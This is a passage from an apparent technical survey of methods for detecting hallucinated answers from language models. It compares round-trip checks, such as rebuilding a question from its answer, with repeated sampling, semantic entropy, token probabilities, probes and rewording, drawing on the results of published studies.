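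Reversed examples about other Olympic hosts would steer the model to the right topic. But Paris also hosted the Games in 1924 and 2024, so the model still has to guess the year. An embedding model may give questions about the 1900 and 1924 Games almost the same vector, so the true answer would pass. The same tolerance could also pass a false answer, such as "Paris" for the 1904 Games, which took place in St. Louis, because the rebuilt question might differ from the original only in the year. Comparing the years strictly would catch this error but would also flag the true answer whenever the model guessed 1924.

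Sometimes the model fails to write any valid question. *Reverse Question Answering* (2024) describes a model that was told to write a question whose only answer was 488. It asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77. When the researchers asked the model this question, it correctly answered 77. A tester who rebuilds questions from numbers will therefore flag some correct answers because the model is bad at the return step, which lowers r_C.

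A model is unlikely to rebuild the original question from an answer such as "I don't know", because the answer contains nothing about the question's subject. Deng and colleagues count such replies as truthful, so a tester should remove them before running the check.

Asking for a fuller answer makes the question easier to recover. "Paris, where the Games ran alongside the world's fair and women competed for the first time" points to 1900 without mentioning the year or the Olympics. But longer answers take more compute to generate, and each added detail may be false. A wrong detail could lead the model to a different question even though "Paris" was right. True details could also lead it back to the original question when the city was wrong. Longer answers are also more likely to repeat the question.

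Another option is to give the rebuilding model some context. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) contains a prompt for a related task, in which a model reverses a question so that its original subject becomes the answer. The prompt lets the model add details from the context if the reversed question would otherwise have several answers, but forbids hints that would let someone answer without knowing the fact being tested. A tester who adds context to the rebuilding step needs a similar rule. Telling the model that the question concerns the Olympics would be reasonable, but adding the year would reveal nearly all of the original question.

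### Comparing the conditions of a problem

A model can rebuild a mathematics problem from a full solution instead of a short answer, but a small difference between two problems can change the result completely. *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the original and rebuilt problems condition by condition. The name is short for "reversing chain-of-thought", where a chain of thought is a solution written out step by step.

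In one of their examples, Lana has 72 nickels and puts them into stacks of 8. The problem asks how many stacks she can make. The model's solution divides 72 by 5 and concludes that she can make 14. The check then has four steps:

1. The model receives only the solution and rebuilds the problem. It writes that Lana has 72 nickels and wants to stack them in piles of 5.
2. It lists the conditions of both problems. The original has 72 nickels and stacks of 8, and the rebuilt version has 72 nickels and stacks of 5.
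3. It judges whether each condition in one list follows from the other list. Stacks of 8 don't follow from the rebuilt list, so the solution overlooked that condition. Stacks of 5 don't follow from the original list, so the solution invented that one.
4. It judges whether both problems ask for the same thing. Here they do.

The model receives the list of differences and revises its solution to 9 stacks.

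The last comparison catches misread questions. In another example, a mailman delivers 4 pieces of junk mail to each house in 81 blocks of 12 houses, and the problem asks how many pieces he delivers per block. The solution gives the total for all the blocks, 3,888, and the rebuilt problem also asks for the total rather than the number per block.

Comparing the original and rebuilt problems as wholes lowered accuracy. In one example, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles, and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3. The rebuilt problem split all the items into groups of 3, which changes the answer from 3 to 45. The model judged the two problems to be the same when it compared them as wholes, but comparing their conditions separately revealed the difference. On the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, ChatGPT solved 79.0% of the problems without a check, 82.0% after revisions based on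 separate conditions, and 74.2% after revisions based on whole problems. The whole-problem revisions therefore replaced more right answers with wrong ones than they corrected.

Xue and colleagues also examined 100 problems that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, and recorded how often their method found the cause:

| Cause of the error | Problems | Cause found |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | 6 | 5 |
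| Invented condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as faulty calculation or logic | 55 | 0 |

The method found 26 of the 45 errors it was designed to find and none of the other errors. It missed the others because of how the check works. If the model had correctly chosen to divide 72 by 8 but calculated the result as 8, the solution would still have contained both conditions, and the rebuilt problem would have matched the original perfectly. For errors of this kind, r_W is close to 1.

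Xue and colleagues discuss an earlier method, Self-Verification, which takes the answer as given and asks for one of the original conditions. In the nickel example, the tester could ask how many nickels there are in 8 stacks of 8. The result is 64, not the original 72, which shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the condition that the solution changed, as RCoT does.

A correct solution may also leave out an irrelevant condition. In one test problem, Danny finds 71 bottle caps and 24 wrappers at the park, and now has 28 bottle caps and 16 wrappers. The problem asks how many more caps than wrappers he has now. The correct solution subtracts 16 from 28 and doesn't use the numbers he found at the park, so a strict comparison would report two overlooked conditions. The prompt for listing conditions therefore tells the model to leave out anything unrelated to the calculation. This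 makes the check depend on the model's judgment of what is relevant, which may be what it got wrong.

The comparison by conditions uses many tokens. RCoT used an average of 1,831 per problem, about ten times as many as a single solution. Across seven datasets, three runs of RCoT per problem reached an average accuracy of 84.5%. A majority vote over 30 ordinary solutions, which used about the same number of tokens, reached 83.5%.

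*CCQA* (2025) is a less compute-intensive method that uses rebuilt questions to choose among several solutions from a small language model. Small models are bad at rebuilding questions from their own solutions, so a separate lightweight model, a version of Flan-T5 specialized in writing questions, rebuilds a question from each solution. A program can then select the solution whose question is most similar to the original, without a fixed threshold. But a solution with an arithmetic slip can still lead back to the original question and be selected.

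### Round trips in translation

People have long used a similar test for machine translation. They translate a text into another language and back, then compare the result with the original. The test requires no human translation and no knowledge of the other language. Unlike the perturbation tests, it leaves the source text unchanged.

The result of a round-trip check depends heavily on how the original is compared with the returned text. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) points out that BLEU, which scores shared word sequences, penalizes a returned sentence that keeps the meaning but changes the words. The paper replaces BLEU with measures of meaning, including SBERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings. It concludes that round trips can then measure translation quality, and links the results to how well each measure recognizes paraphrases. *Quality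 Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) also uses embeddings and warns that the approach still has pitfalls.

A better measure of similarity can't detect errors that cancel out. If a system translates "He works at the bank" into French with "rive", the word for a riverbank, "rive" can become "bank" again on the way back, and the English sentence will match the original. A system that leaves a difficult word untranslated will also get it back intact. In both cases the wrong translation keeps the information needed to restore the original, just as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" keeps enough to restore the question "What is the capital of Australia?" When a sentence comes back changed, the error may be in the second translation.

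### Round trips in code

Programs allow a stricter comparison, because a tester can run them. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had a model describe a piece of code in plain English, deleted the code, and had the same model write it again from the description. The new code counted as correct if it passed the project's existing tests. With x for the original code, y for a description and x̂ for the rebuilt code, round-trip correctness is

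RTC(x) = (1 / (N_f × N_b)) Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(x̂, x)

Here sim is 1 if the new code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. N_f is the number of descriptions, normally three, and N_b is the number of programs written from each, normally one. If one of three descriptions leads to code that passes all the tests, the score is 1/3.

The score was meant to compare models without collecting human-written tasks. Across seven models, it correlated at 0.96 with ordinary benchmark results on both HumanEval and ARCADE, a set of data science tasks. This shows that the average score ranks models well, but not that a failed round trip reliably identifies a bad description or program.

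Tests also check only part of what a program does. When Allamanis and colleagues picked pieces of code from open-source projects, they could delete about 40% of them without changing any test result. They excluded these pieces because any replacement would have passed.

Their method has its own leakage problem, because a model that copied the code into the description would get a perfect score. They limited descriptions to 128 characters to make the models summarize and to keep wordier models from gaining an advantage, not to prevent copying. Allamanis and colleagues consider copying unlikely in ordinary models, but warn that it could arise if developers train a model to score well on round trips. This warning is relevant to *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), which trains one network to explain a formal certificate and another to rebuild the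 certificate from the explanation. A symbolic program compares the facts in the two certificates, so it can detect a single invented fact that an embedding might miss. But the training rewards any explanation from which the second network can recover the certificate, even if a human reader would misunderstand it.

A model can also infer the missing code from the code around it. To account for this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with the comment "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting success rate from the rate with the description. They call the difference the forward lift. On HumanEval, Gemini Nano 2's descriptions raised its round-trip pass rate by only 3.7 percentage points, from 15.2% to 18.9%, while DeepSeekCoder's raised its rate from 9.8% to 40.2%.

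A tester could use the same subtraction to find chat answers that repeat enough of the question for a model to rebuild it without the key fact. For "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the tester would blank out "Sydney" and have a model rebuild the question from the rest. The model would still recover the question perfectly, so the difference would be zero and the original score would carry no information about the city. For "The capital is Canberra", blanking out the city would remove the only clue to the country, and the score should drop. This method doubles the number of questions the model has to rebuild. A zero difference also can't show whether Sydney is the right answer, only that the tester needs another check.

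## Comparison with repeated sampling and other uncertainty estimates

Repeated sampling is the most common check that doesn't involve reconstruction. Others use the model's token probabilities or internal states, have the model rate its own answer, or change the question.

### Repeated sampling

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested *SelfCheckGPT* on the 238 GPT-3 biographies that Gupta and colleagues later used to test ConFactCheck. They had GPT-3 write each biography 20 more times at a temperature of 1, then scored each sentence of the original by how well the new versions supported it.

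SelfCheckGPT compares five ways of measuring whether newly generated versions of a text support each sentence of the original. The most accurate is to ask a language model, for each new version, whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 versions support a sentence and six don't, it scores 0.3. The test biographies have about eight sentences each, so checking one takes 20 new biographies and about 160 judgments. Using a small model trained to recognize contradictions takes less computation. Counting words and flagging sentences that contain a word rarely found in the other versions takes the least.

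Human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences, so guessing at random gives an AUC-PR of 0.73. The middle column below covers a harder task, finding wholly invented sentences in biographies that were not invented from start to finish:

| Method | AUC-PR, all errors | AUC-PR, wholly invented sentences | Correlation with human scores for whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 | – |
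| Average token improbability | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.57 |
| Highest token improbability | 0.875 | 0.359 | 0.58 |
| Samples, rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.65 |
| Samples, contradiction model | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.74 |
| Samples, language model as judge | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.78 |

Four samples did almost as well as 20, with a correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.78. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article raised the score for wholly invented sentences from 0.532 to 0.653. A tester who has a reliable reference text should therefore use it.

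Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, also starts from repeated samples. A program puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other, then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne. The entropy is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

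Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. An even split between two cities would give 0.69, which is lower than 0.80 even though each city has a smaller share than the leading answer did in that case. This is because entropy also rises with the number of competing meanings.

This version only counts the answers in each group, so it works with any chat model. The original weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, so it needs access to those probabilities.

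Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so every answer in the example gets the same 0.80, including the lone "Melbourne". To score a particular answer, the tester can calculate the share of the other nine samples that agree with it, which is 6/9 for Canberra, 1/9 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. The tester can use entropy to help decide whether the model should answer a question at all, and the share of agreement to help decide whether to trust the answer it gave.

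### Token probabilities

If the provider exposes token probabilities, a tester can use them without running the model again. Manakul and colleagues summarized a sentence of J tokens in two ways, where p_j is the probability of token j:

Average = −(1/J) Σ_j log p_j

Highest = max_j (−log p_j)

Suppose a model writes a 20-token sentence, giving an invented surname a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.9. The average negative log probability is 0.22, compared with 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. In a longer text, the surname would hardly affect the average. The highest value is 2.30 at any length, and it identifies the doubtful word. But an unusual choice of words in a true sentence would give the same result. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out, token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording.

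Using another model's probabilities to detect hallucination works poorly. When Manakul and colleagues scored the GPT-3 biographies with LLaMA-30B, the highest token improbability had a correlation of −0.23 with the human scores, so the more accurate biographies tended to be rated as more likely to contain hallucinations. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that this approach works poorly with GPT-2.

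Limited access to a model often restricts which methods can be used. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 through its official interface, so it could not run any method that needs output probabilities, including the original version of semantic entropy.

### Self-rating

In P(True), the tester follows the question and proposed answer with a prompt asking the model whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model continues with "True". This requires one short run and access to token probabilities. In the stated confidence method, the tester asks the model how sure it is, which works with any chat model.

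Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, compared both with other methods on four question-answering datasets. These are mean AUROC values:

| Method | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.525 |
| P(True) | 0.673 | 0.545 |
| Token probabilities | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.619 | 0.595 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Linear probe | 0.717 | 0.680 |
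| Sample-Specific Prompting | 0.754 | 0.727 |

Stated confidence performed close to chance on both models. P(True) varied widely. On Llama, it scored 0.767 on questions about a supplied passage, higher than every other method, but only 0.532 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

These are small models, and self-rating may work better on larger ones. Farquhar and colleagues saw P(True) improve with model size and suggest it could become more competitive for very capable models on familiar subjects.

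### Probes on hidden states

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that is trained to predict from the hidden state whether an answer is right. It adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labeled answers. Luo and colleagues trained their probe on 100 labeled examples, using the hidden state of the answer's last token.

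A probe may learn features of its training questions that don't apply elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a probe across 30 combinations of model and task, drawing ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for the probe, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that didn't group answers by meaning. The probe did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

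*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains the classifier to predict a question's semantic entropy instead of whether the answer is right. This removes the need to label answers as right or wrong, and the tester needs repeated samples only for training. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the approach as needing less computation while maintaining detection quality. But even a perfect probe would give a low score to a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, because the semantic entropy would also be low.

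### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an error that repeated sampling misses. Asked whether 3,691 is prime, GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered that it wasn't and gave false divisors. When asked whether the number's only factors were itself and one, the model correctly said yes.

SAC³ has the model write ten rewordings of the question and discards any that change its meaning. The model answers the rest, and a verifier model can answer them too. A language model then compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair. Comparing the answers alone would be misleading, since "no, it isn't prime" and "yes, it has other factors" mean the same thing. The score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original.

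With rewording alone, AUROC rose from 0.659 to 0.994 on questions about prime numbers and from 0.561 to 0.997 on questions about US senators. These results are weak evidence of performance on natural errors, because the researchers wrote the wrong answers from a template. Every number in the prime-number questions was prime, so a model that output "yes" to every reworded question would have separated right from wrong answers perfectly.

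Two sets of 250 answers that people had labeled by hand give a better idea of the benefit:

| Method | HotpotQA | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Reworded questions, same model | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Reworded questions, Falcon 7B as verifier | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Reworded questions, Guanaco 33B as verifier | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Both models combined, with Guanaco 33B | 0.870 | 0.772 |

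Rewording improved AUROC by about 0.07 on both datasets. Adding a verifier helped only on HotpotQA, and relying on the weaker verifier on NQ Open performed worse than repeated sampling. Using more than about five rewordings brought little further improvement, so Zhang and colleagues recommend two to four as a reasonable compromise.

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, also reword the question, but they measure how varied the questions are that could have led to a given answer. This resembles rebuilding the question, except that no model writes a question from the answer. The method uses the original question and nine rewordings, with several answers to each. For every question i, a program calculates a return probability in two steps. It starts at the answer to question i and jumps to one of the ten answers, favoring similar ones. It then takes the question behind that answer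 and jumps to one of the ten questions, again favoring similar ones. With p_i for the probability of ending at question i, the score is

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

The program averages this over different selections from the repeated answers. If the similarity measure treated all ten questions as identical, every p_i would be one tenth and the score would be the same whatever the model answered. The rewordings therefore have to differ noticeably, which may be why Song and colleagues got better results by swapping and deleting words than by using ChatGPT's paraphrases.

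On GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT's paraphrases, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC on all five datasets, from 0.695 on school arithmetic to 0.788 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy scored between 0.518 and 0.679. Inv-Entropy beat the best competing method by 0.13 on multiple-choice exam questions but by at most 0.05 on the other four datasets, where the uncertainty of each estimate was similar in size to the lead.

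### Perturbing the model's processing

Luo and colleagues' own method, Sample-Specific Prompting, adds a short text after the answer and measures how much the model's hidden states change. One small network adjusts the added text for each question, and another extracts the relevant features from the hidden states. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the features before and after the addition.

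A large change counts as evidence that the answer is true, the reverse of a round-trip check. Luo and colleagues reason that a true answer depends on evidence in the input, which the added text can obscure, whereas an invented answer has little support to begin with. However, the training reinforces this pattern by rewarding the networks for large changes on true answers and small changes on false ones. Without the feature-extracting network, the mean AUROC on Llama fell from 0.754 to 0.658, so the difference that exists without training may be fairly small.

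In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) remove words from the question. In their example, a model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model connects Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton and that this connection outweighs the other clue.

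The method first blanks out each keyword and measures how much the model's preference between the two answers changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the test on the rest. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading word often makes the model prefer the correct answer, but if the original answer was right, removing the decisive word usually leaves the model with no clear preference. A classifier trained on labeled examples uses the whole pattern of changes to tell these cases apart. The size of the first change is not enough, because right answers depended on single keywords about as much as wrong ones did.

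The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The ScientistQA column covers only questions for which a separate test had confirmed that the model knew the relevant facts:

| Method | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Best method using hidden states | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
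| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |

The comparison somewhat favors keyword removal, since SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy don't learn from labeled answers. On the full ScientistQA set, which includes facts the model may not know, keyword removal fell to 0.794.

Tong and colleagues argue that different detectors suit different errors. They distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by a misleading clue, and unstable reasoning, and they expect keyword removal to work best on distraction. That expectation doesn't fully explain their results, because distraction accounted for only 11% of the errors on TriviaQA, where keyword removal did best, and 47% on GSM8K, where it did worst. They attribute the weak result on GSM8K to arithmetic errors that arise over many steps rather than from a single word.

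### When sampling and round trips disagree

Repeated sampling measures whether the model would give the same answer again from the start. A round-trip check measures whether a particular output survives the removal of one of its parts. In these hypothetical cases, the two methods reach opposite verdicts:

| Case | Repeated sampling | Round-trip check |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses who designed an obscure town hall, then adds details that fit the guess | Flags the answer, because other samples name other architects | Passes it if the cut comes after the name, because the name leads back to the same details |
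| The model always puts the same false date in a biography, but gives another date when asked directly | Passes the date | Flags the date when the tester asks for it separately |
| A user asks for an interesting fact about Denmark, and the model gives a true one | Flags the answer, because other samples contain other facts | Passes it when the tester asks for that fact again |
| The model correctly names Paris as the host of the 1900 Olympics | Passes the answer | Flags it if the rebuilt question asks for the capital of France |

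Sampling gives the correct result for the town hall and the Olympics, while the round-trip check does so for the date and the Danish fact. Sampling can misclassify a free choice between true answers as uncertainty, as it does with the Danish fact. Rewording a question can correct some repeated errors, but it doesn't solve this problem.

A tester can also combine the two, as Farquhar and colleagues did when they sampled several answers about each claim in GPT-4's biographies.

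### Evidence that consistency tracks correctness

Xiao and colleagues found that, on average, correct answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. They also confirmed on all eight datasets that, on average, correct answers are more similar to other correct answers than wrong answers are, and that correct answers resemble each other more than wrong answers resemble each other. The effect was strongest when answers were compared only with correct ones, but a tester can't make that comparison without already knowing which answers are correct.

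They then used an answer's average similarity to all the other samples as its confidence score. The best results came from averages that give extra weight to low similarities, such as the harmonic mean. These are the AUROC values on conversational questions (CoQA), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and database queries (Spider):

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
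| P(True) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Similarity to other samples, harmonic mean | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Part of the effect on ordinary questions may come from how the researchers measured it. They counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and they also used shared words to measure similarity between answers. Two answers that both overlap with the reference will usually overlap with each other. The database queries avoid this problem because a query counted as correct only if running it returned the right result. The score of 0.76 on those queries is therefore better evidence that consistency itself carries information about correctness.

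Sampling at several temperatures also produced larger differences between correct and wrong answers than sampling at 0.25 alone. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness if the settings rarely let the model answer differently, as with round trips under greedy decoding.

This evidence supports round-trip checks only indirectly, since it concerns complete answers that the model wrote independently.

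### Access, cost and blind spots

The table uses the settings from the main studies and leaves out the cost of the original answer.

| Method | Access needed | Extra model calls | Locates the error? | Main errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking and refilling | Probabilities from a masked diffusion model | 16 runs | Partly, through the probability of each token | False text that is typical for the model |
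| Asking for single facts | Text; probabilities for the confidence test | One answer per fact, plus writing questions and judging | Yes, the fact | False facts that the model repeats |
| Regenerating the ending | Visible reasoning that the model can continue | One continuation, often about 25% of an answer | No | Mistakes in the part kept |
| Rebuilding the question | Text | Five questions | No, except when comparing conditions | False answers that repeat the question |
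| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 20 samples, plus judging | Yes, the sentence | Errors that recur in the samples |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or probabilities for the original version | Ten samples, plus grouping | No, unless applied to single claims | Errors that recur in the samples |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | None | Yes, the token | Errors written with high confidence |
| P(True) | Probabilities | One short run | No | Errors that the model rates as true |
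| Stated confidence | Text | One short reply | No | Errors stated with high confidence |
| Probe | Hidden states and labeled answers | None | Not when it uses only the last token | Errors unlike those in training |
| SAC³ | Text from two models | Ten answers from the first model and 11 from the verifier, plus rewording and comparing | No | Errors that survive rewording and that both models make |
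| Inv-Entropy | Text | Several answers to each of ten questions | No | Errors that survive rewording |
| Sample-Specific Prompting | Hidden states and labeled answers | Writing the added text, then two runs | No | Errors unlike those in training |
| Keyword removal | Model internals, labeled answers and a competing answer | At least one run per keyword in each of two stages | It finds the misleading word in the question | Missing knowledge and errors spread over many steps |

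Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single type of detector works well in all circumstances and recommend combining different types. On GSM8K, Tong and colleagues combined keyword removal with another type of detector and got an AUROC of 0.821, slightly above the 0.806 of the best single method.

### Comparing methods at equal compute

The number of calls is a poor measure of compute, because one call may produce a whole biography and another a single word. For a 200-token answer, ten new samples require 2,000 tokens, while rewriting the last quarter once requires 50. With 2,000 tokens, the tester could rewrite the ending 40 times or try several different cut points. A fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of compute and use the best settings for each. It should also count the text that a judge reads, which can be long even when the reply is only "yes" or "no".

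SelfCheckGPT performs nearly as well with four samples as with 20, so a comparison with the 20-sample version will exaggerate how much computation a new method saves.

Sampling can also take less computation without using fewer samples. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, put the usual computation at 5 to 10 times that of a single answer, but note that much of it is repeated. If two answers both begin "The capital of Brazil is", the model calculates the same probabilities twice. Their program stores the calculations and reuses them until a new answer differs from all the earlier ones. This step alone doesn't change what the model would write. To save more computation, the program also makes the model less random on words that carry little of the answer, and on words the model already gives a high probability.

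With all these steps, sampling ran 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast on two seven-billion-parameter models. Averaged over seven detection scores, AUROC never fell by more than 0.005 on any combination of model and dataset. The AUROC of individual scores varied more, and SelfCheckGPT's fell from 0.651 to 0.601 in one case. The program needs extra memory and control over how the model runs, so a customer who can only send prompts can't use it.

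The same idea could help when regenerating an ending, because the model has already processed the opening that is kept. Single-fact questions share much less text with the original answer, so less can be reused.

### Comparisons on the same data

No published study appears to compare several forms of the round-trip check with these alternatives on the same data. Gupta and colleagues tested single-fact questions against sampling methods, and Deng and colleagues included question rebuilding among their detectors, but each covered only one form of the check. Tong and colleagues compared perturbation, hidden-state, sampling and evidence-based methods, but no round-trip check.

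Combining scores from separate studies can't fill this gap. Even on TriviaQA, the same two sampling methods gave very different AUROC values:

| Study | Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | 0.864 | 0.649 |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 0.785 | 0.776 |
| Tong and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.708 | 0.747 |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 0.579 | – |

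Semantic entropy performed much better than SelfCheckGPT in one study and worse in another. The studies used different models, sampling settings and ways of labeling answers, so a round-trip check with an AUROC of 0.75 in its own study could be better or worse than either method.

A shared test would also show whether the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose repeated sampling and a round-trip check each pass 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, 81% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones pass both, so passing both multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 5. If the checks are wrong on exactly the same answers, passing both multiplies the odds by only 2.25, the same as passing one.

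## Errors the checks miss and true answers they flag

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time, and a round-trip check is likely to miss it too, so combining the two does little to catch such errors. Tan and colleagues measured how common these self-consistent errors are and how well several kinds of detector find them.

### Errors that return in every sample

The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The model generated 15 sampled answers to each question at a temperature of 0.5, and all of them had to match its greedy answer in meaning.

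Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer unstable errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

The researchers then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they built two test sets with the same numbers of right and wrong answers. In one set all the wrong answers were unstable, and in the other all were self-consistent. The table gives the range of AUROC across models and datasets:

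| Method | Unstable errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, tested on a different dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, tested on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails partly because the researchers selected errors with almost no entropy. Some right answers vary more, so the errors can score as less likely to be wrong than the right answers, which pushes AUROC below 0.5. The selection doesn't directly determine the token probabilities, self-ratings or hidden states, so the drops in the other rows are better evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to detect.

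A detector's overall AUROC depends on the mix of errors in the test set. If the right answers stay the same, it is the average of the AUROCs for unstable and self-consistent errors, weighted by each type's share of the errors. For example, a detector that scores 0.90 on unstable errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones has an overall AUROC of 0.81 if 20% of the errors are self-consistent, but 0.63 if 60% are. A detector's score can therefore fall when a developer switches to a better model, because the better model makes fewer of the errors that the detector was good at finding.

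Agreement among samples can mislead on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples, with 50 per question in each test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the samples agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A smaller check on three Claude models found similar overconfidence.

### How post-training can make errors more stable

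Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model through further training called post-training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. They called an error confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models each made 38 to 104 such errors, and the chat models 560 to 2,061. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables give different counts for some models, such as 924 and 1,768 for the chat version of Qwen3-8B. With ordinary chat prompts, the increase is at least tenfold in every table.

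The researchers then took 1,000 confident errors from two chat models and sampled ten new answers to each question. Each cell gives the result for Mistral-7B and then for Qwen3-8B:

| Temperature | Errors that persisted | Right answer appeared | AUROC of agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% / 96.1% | 1.2% / 0.8% | 0.512 / 0.506 |
| 0.5 | 82.6% / 86.8% | 3.8% / 2.6% | 0.528 / 0.511 |
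| 0.7 | 68.4% / 72.3% | 7.1% / 5.9% | 0.535 / 0.516 |
| 1.0 | 44.1% / 49.5% | 12.4% / 10.8% | 0.548 / 0.525 |

Raising the temperature made the errors less persistent but barely helped to detect them, presumably because confident right answers also became less stable. For a yes-or-no check, an AUROC of 0.535 would mean that r_C was only 7 percentage points higher than r_W. The best signal the researchers found among confident answers was the entropy of the model's final probabilities, which requires access to those probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.686 on Mistral and 0.732 on Qwen.

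Post-training may also turn a one-time guess into an error the model repeats consistently. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies reinforcement learning that rewards a model for a correct final answer and ignores false claims in the reasoning before it. In the paper's example, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward for the right answer reinforces the whole text, including the false claim.

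They trained six open models this way and collected false claims from the rewarded reasoning. To measure whether a model had memorized a false claim, they made the claim one of the options in a multiple-choice question. The models' tendency to choose the claim rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false claims about questions left out of the training. Retracting a claim made almost no difference. When the researchers added "none of the above" as an option, the models became 7.23 points less likely to choose that option after training reinforced the claim.

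These changes are modest, and a model that chooses a false option on a test won't necessarily write it in an ordinary answer. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the text of the false claims became more probable, but they didn't sample repeated answers. Their study therefore identifies a way self-consistent errors could arise but doesn't show how many arise that way.

### How far the findings extend to round trips

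None of these studies tested a round-trip check, so any conclusion about round trips is an inference. The inference is strongest for checks that regenerate the ending of an answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 15 times from the question alone, it will probably give it again when the tester also supplies the opening of its earlier answer. That opening may already contain the mistake, which would make a different result even less likely.

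For single facts, the strength of the inference depends on how closely the new question resembles the old one. If a user asks where Jørn Utzon was born and the model answers with just a city, the check asks almost the same question again, so it amounts to one more sample. ConFactCheck also asks at a low temperature, where the confident errors were most persistent. But in a long biography, the surrounding text may have led the model to a false fact that it might not repeat when asked directly. The sampling studies are a poor guide to that case because they used short questions.

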